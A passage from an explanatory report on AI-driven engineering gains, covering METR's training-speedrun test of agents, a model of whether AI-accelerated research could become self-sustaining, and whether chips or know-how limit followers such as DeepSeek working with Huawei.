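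METR ran six agents and spent more than $10,000. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, and $3,000 of human work yields a speedup of only 1.2% at METR's rough estimate of $2,500 per 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but they had only selected lucky runs. When METR repeated the measurements, their final programs were no faster than the starting code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 70% of their changes.

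Running experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most attempts, even though each training run took less than two minutes. METR thinks a better setup could cut this cost considerably but would probably not raise the largest speedup the agents achieved. The likely reason is that agents quickly find the kinds of improvement they are good at and then run out, so running the same agent twice does not double the gain. The test does not cover people and agents working together, which may be how AI helps most.

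### Whether the gains would feed on themselves

If AI speeds up AI research, better models could produce still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up without more people or computing power. In their model, it requires:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index and estimate the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, so a 10% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.6 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that 0.6-point rise has to increase research effort by about 10%, or roughly 15% per point.

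The paper compares this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had multiplied their output by about four. That is a gain of 9% per point, below the threshold of 15%, which would have required AI to multiply output by about 9.4.

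The fourfold figure is a self-assessment and probably too high. In a note published by METR, Thomas Kwa argues from the eightfold rise in merged code that individual researchers at Anthropic have become more than twice as productive. If their productivity had exactly doubled, the gain would be only 4.4% per point. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so an average since February 2025 may understate the current gain. The return to research is also uncertain, and halving it would double the threshold.

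Engineering contributes to this loop because faster training code lets a company test more ideas, and more efficient inference lets it run more AI researchers on the same chips. The second effect may be growing quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Still, Cunningham and colleagues consider the inference loop weak for now, because agents in the speedrun gained little from budgets beyond a few thousand dollars.

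Algorithms that work best at large scale could also hold the loop back. In the extreme formula given earlier, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays fixed, capability can never exceed T², however good the algorithms become. An AI system might invent a better architecture that brings almost no benefit until its developer can afford a much larger training run. Until then, the system would also have trouble confirming that the architecture worked.

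Past algorithms may depend on scale only because researchers looked for ideas that suited growing budgets. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might search for methods that work well in small runs, as academic labs do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid improvement on fixed compute is still possible.

Systems engineering can help here because it raises T without new chips. Doubling utilization from 40% to 80% would double T and, in the extreme formula, quadruple capability if A were large enough. But engineers can do this only once. AI-written kernels therefore seem more likely to speed up progress temporarily than to produce a lasting acceleration. Once an AI system had perfected every kernel, further progress would require better algorithms or more chips.

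### Whether followers lack know-how or chips

Forecasts for the leading companies do not directly apply to others, which may lack their engineering or their chips. DeepSeek's work with Huawei suggests that chips now limit at least one strong follower more than engineering does. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs. They describe an exchange in which Huawei supplies hardware and basic software, while DeepSeek supplies models and the engineering to run them well. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its software for Huawei's Ascend processors, including its matrix multiplication kernels, its library for sending tokens to experts, and support for the language it writes kernels in.

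Only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the full specification, so it sells many versions with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory. This gives it more chips to sell, but engineers may have to tune their kernels for several versions.

Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. If they are right, skilled engineers can move to a new type of chip within a few years, as Meta's work with AMD also suggests. The software release alone is weaker evidence, because working kernels do not guarantee that a large training run will be fast or stable. DeepSeek also has unusually strong engineers. A company with plenty of chips but little experience could be limited by its engineering instead, though it can now start from DeepSeek's published code.

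How much an engineering gap matters depends on the measure of capability. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's useful compute would have an error rate about 43% higher, for example 14% instead of 10%. On a test with a maximum score, the difference in scores shrinks as both developers approach the maximum. On an open-ended measure, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader can stay ahead as long as it keeps spending more.

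A follower can close an engineering gap only once, while differences in spending can keep growing. If the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year, a follower that closes a tenfold engineering gap gains as much as the leaders gain from about 20 months of compute growth.
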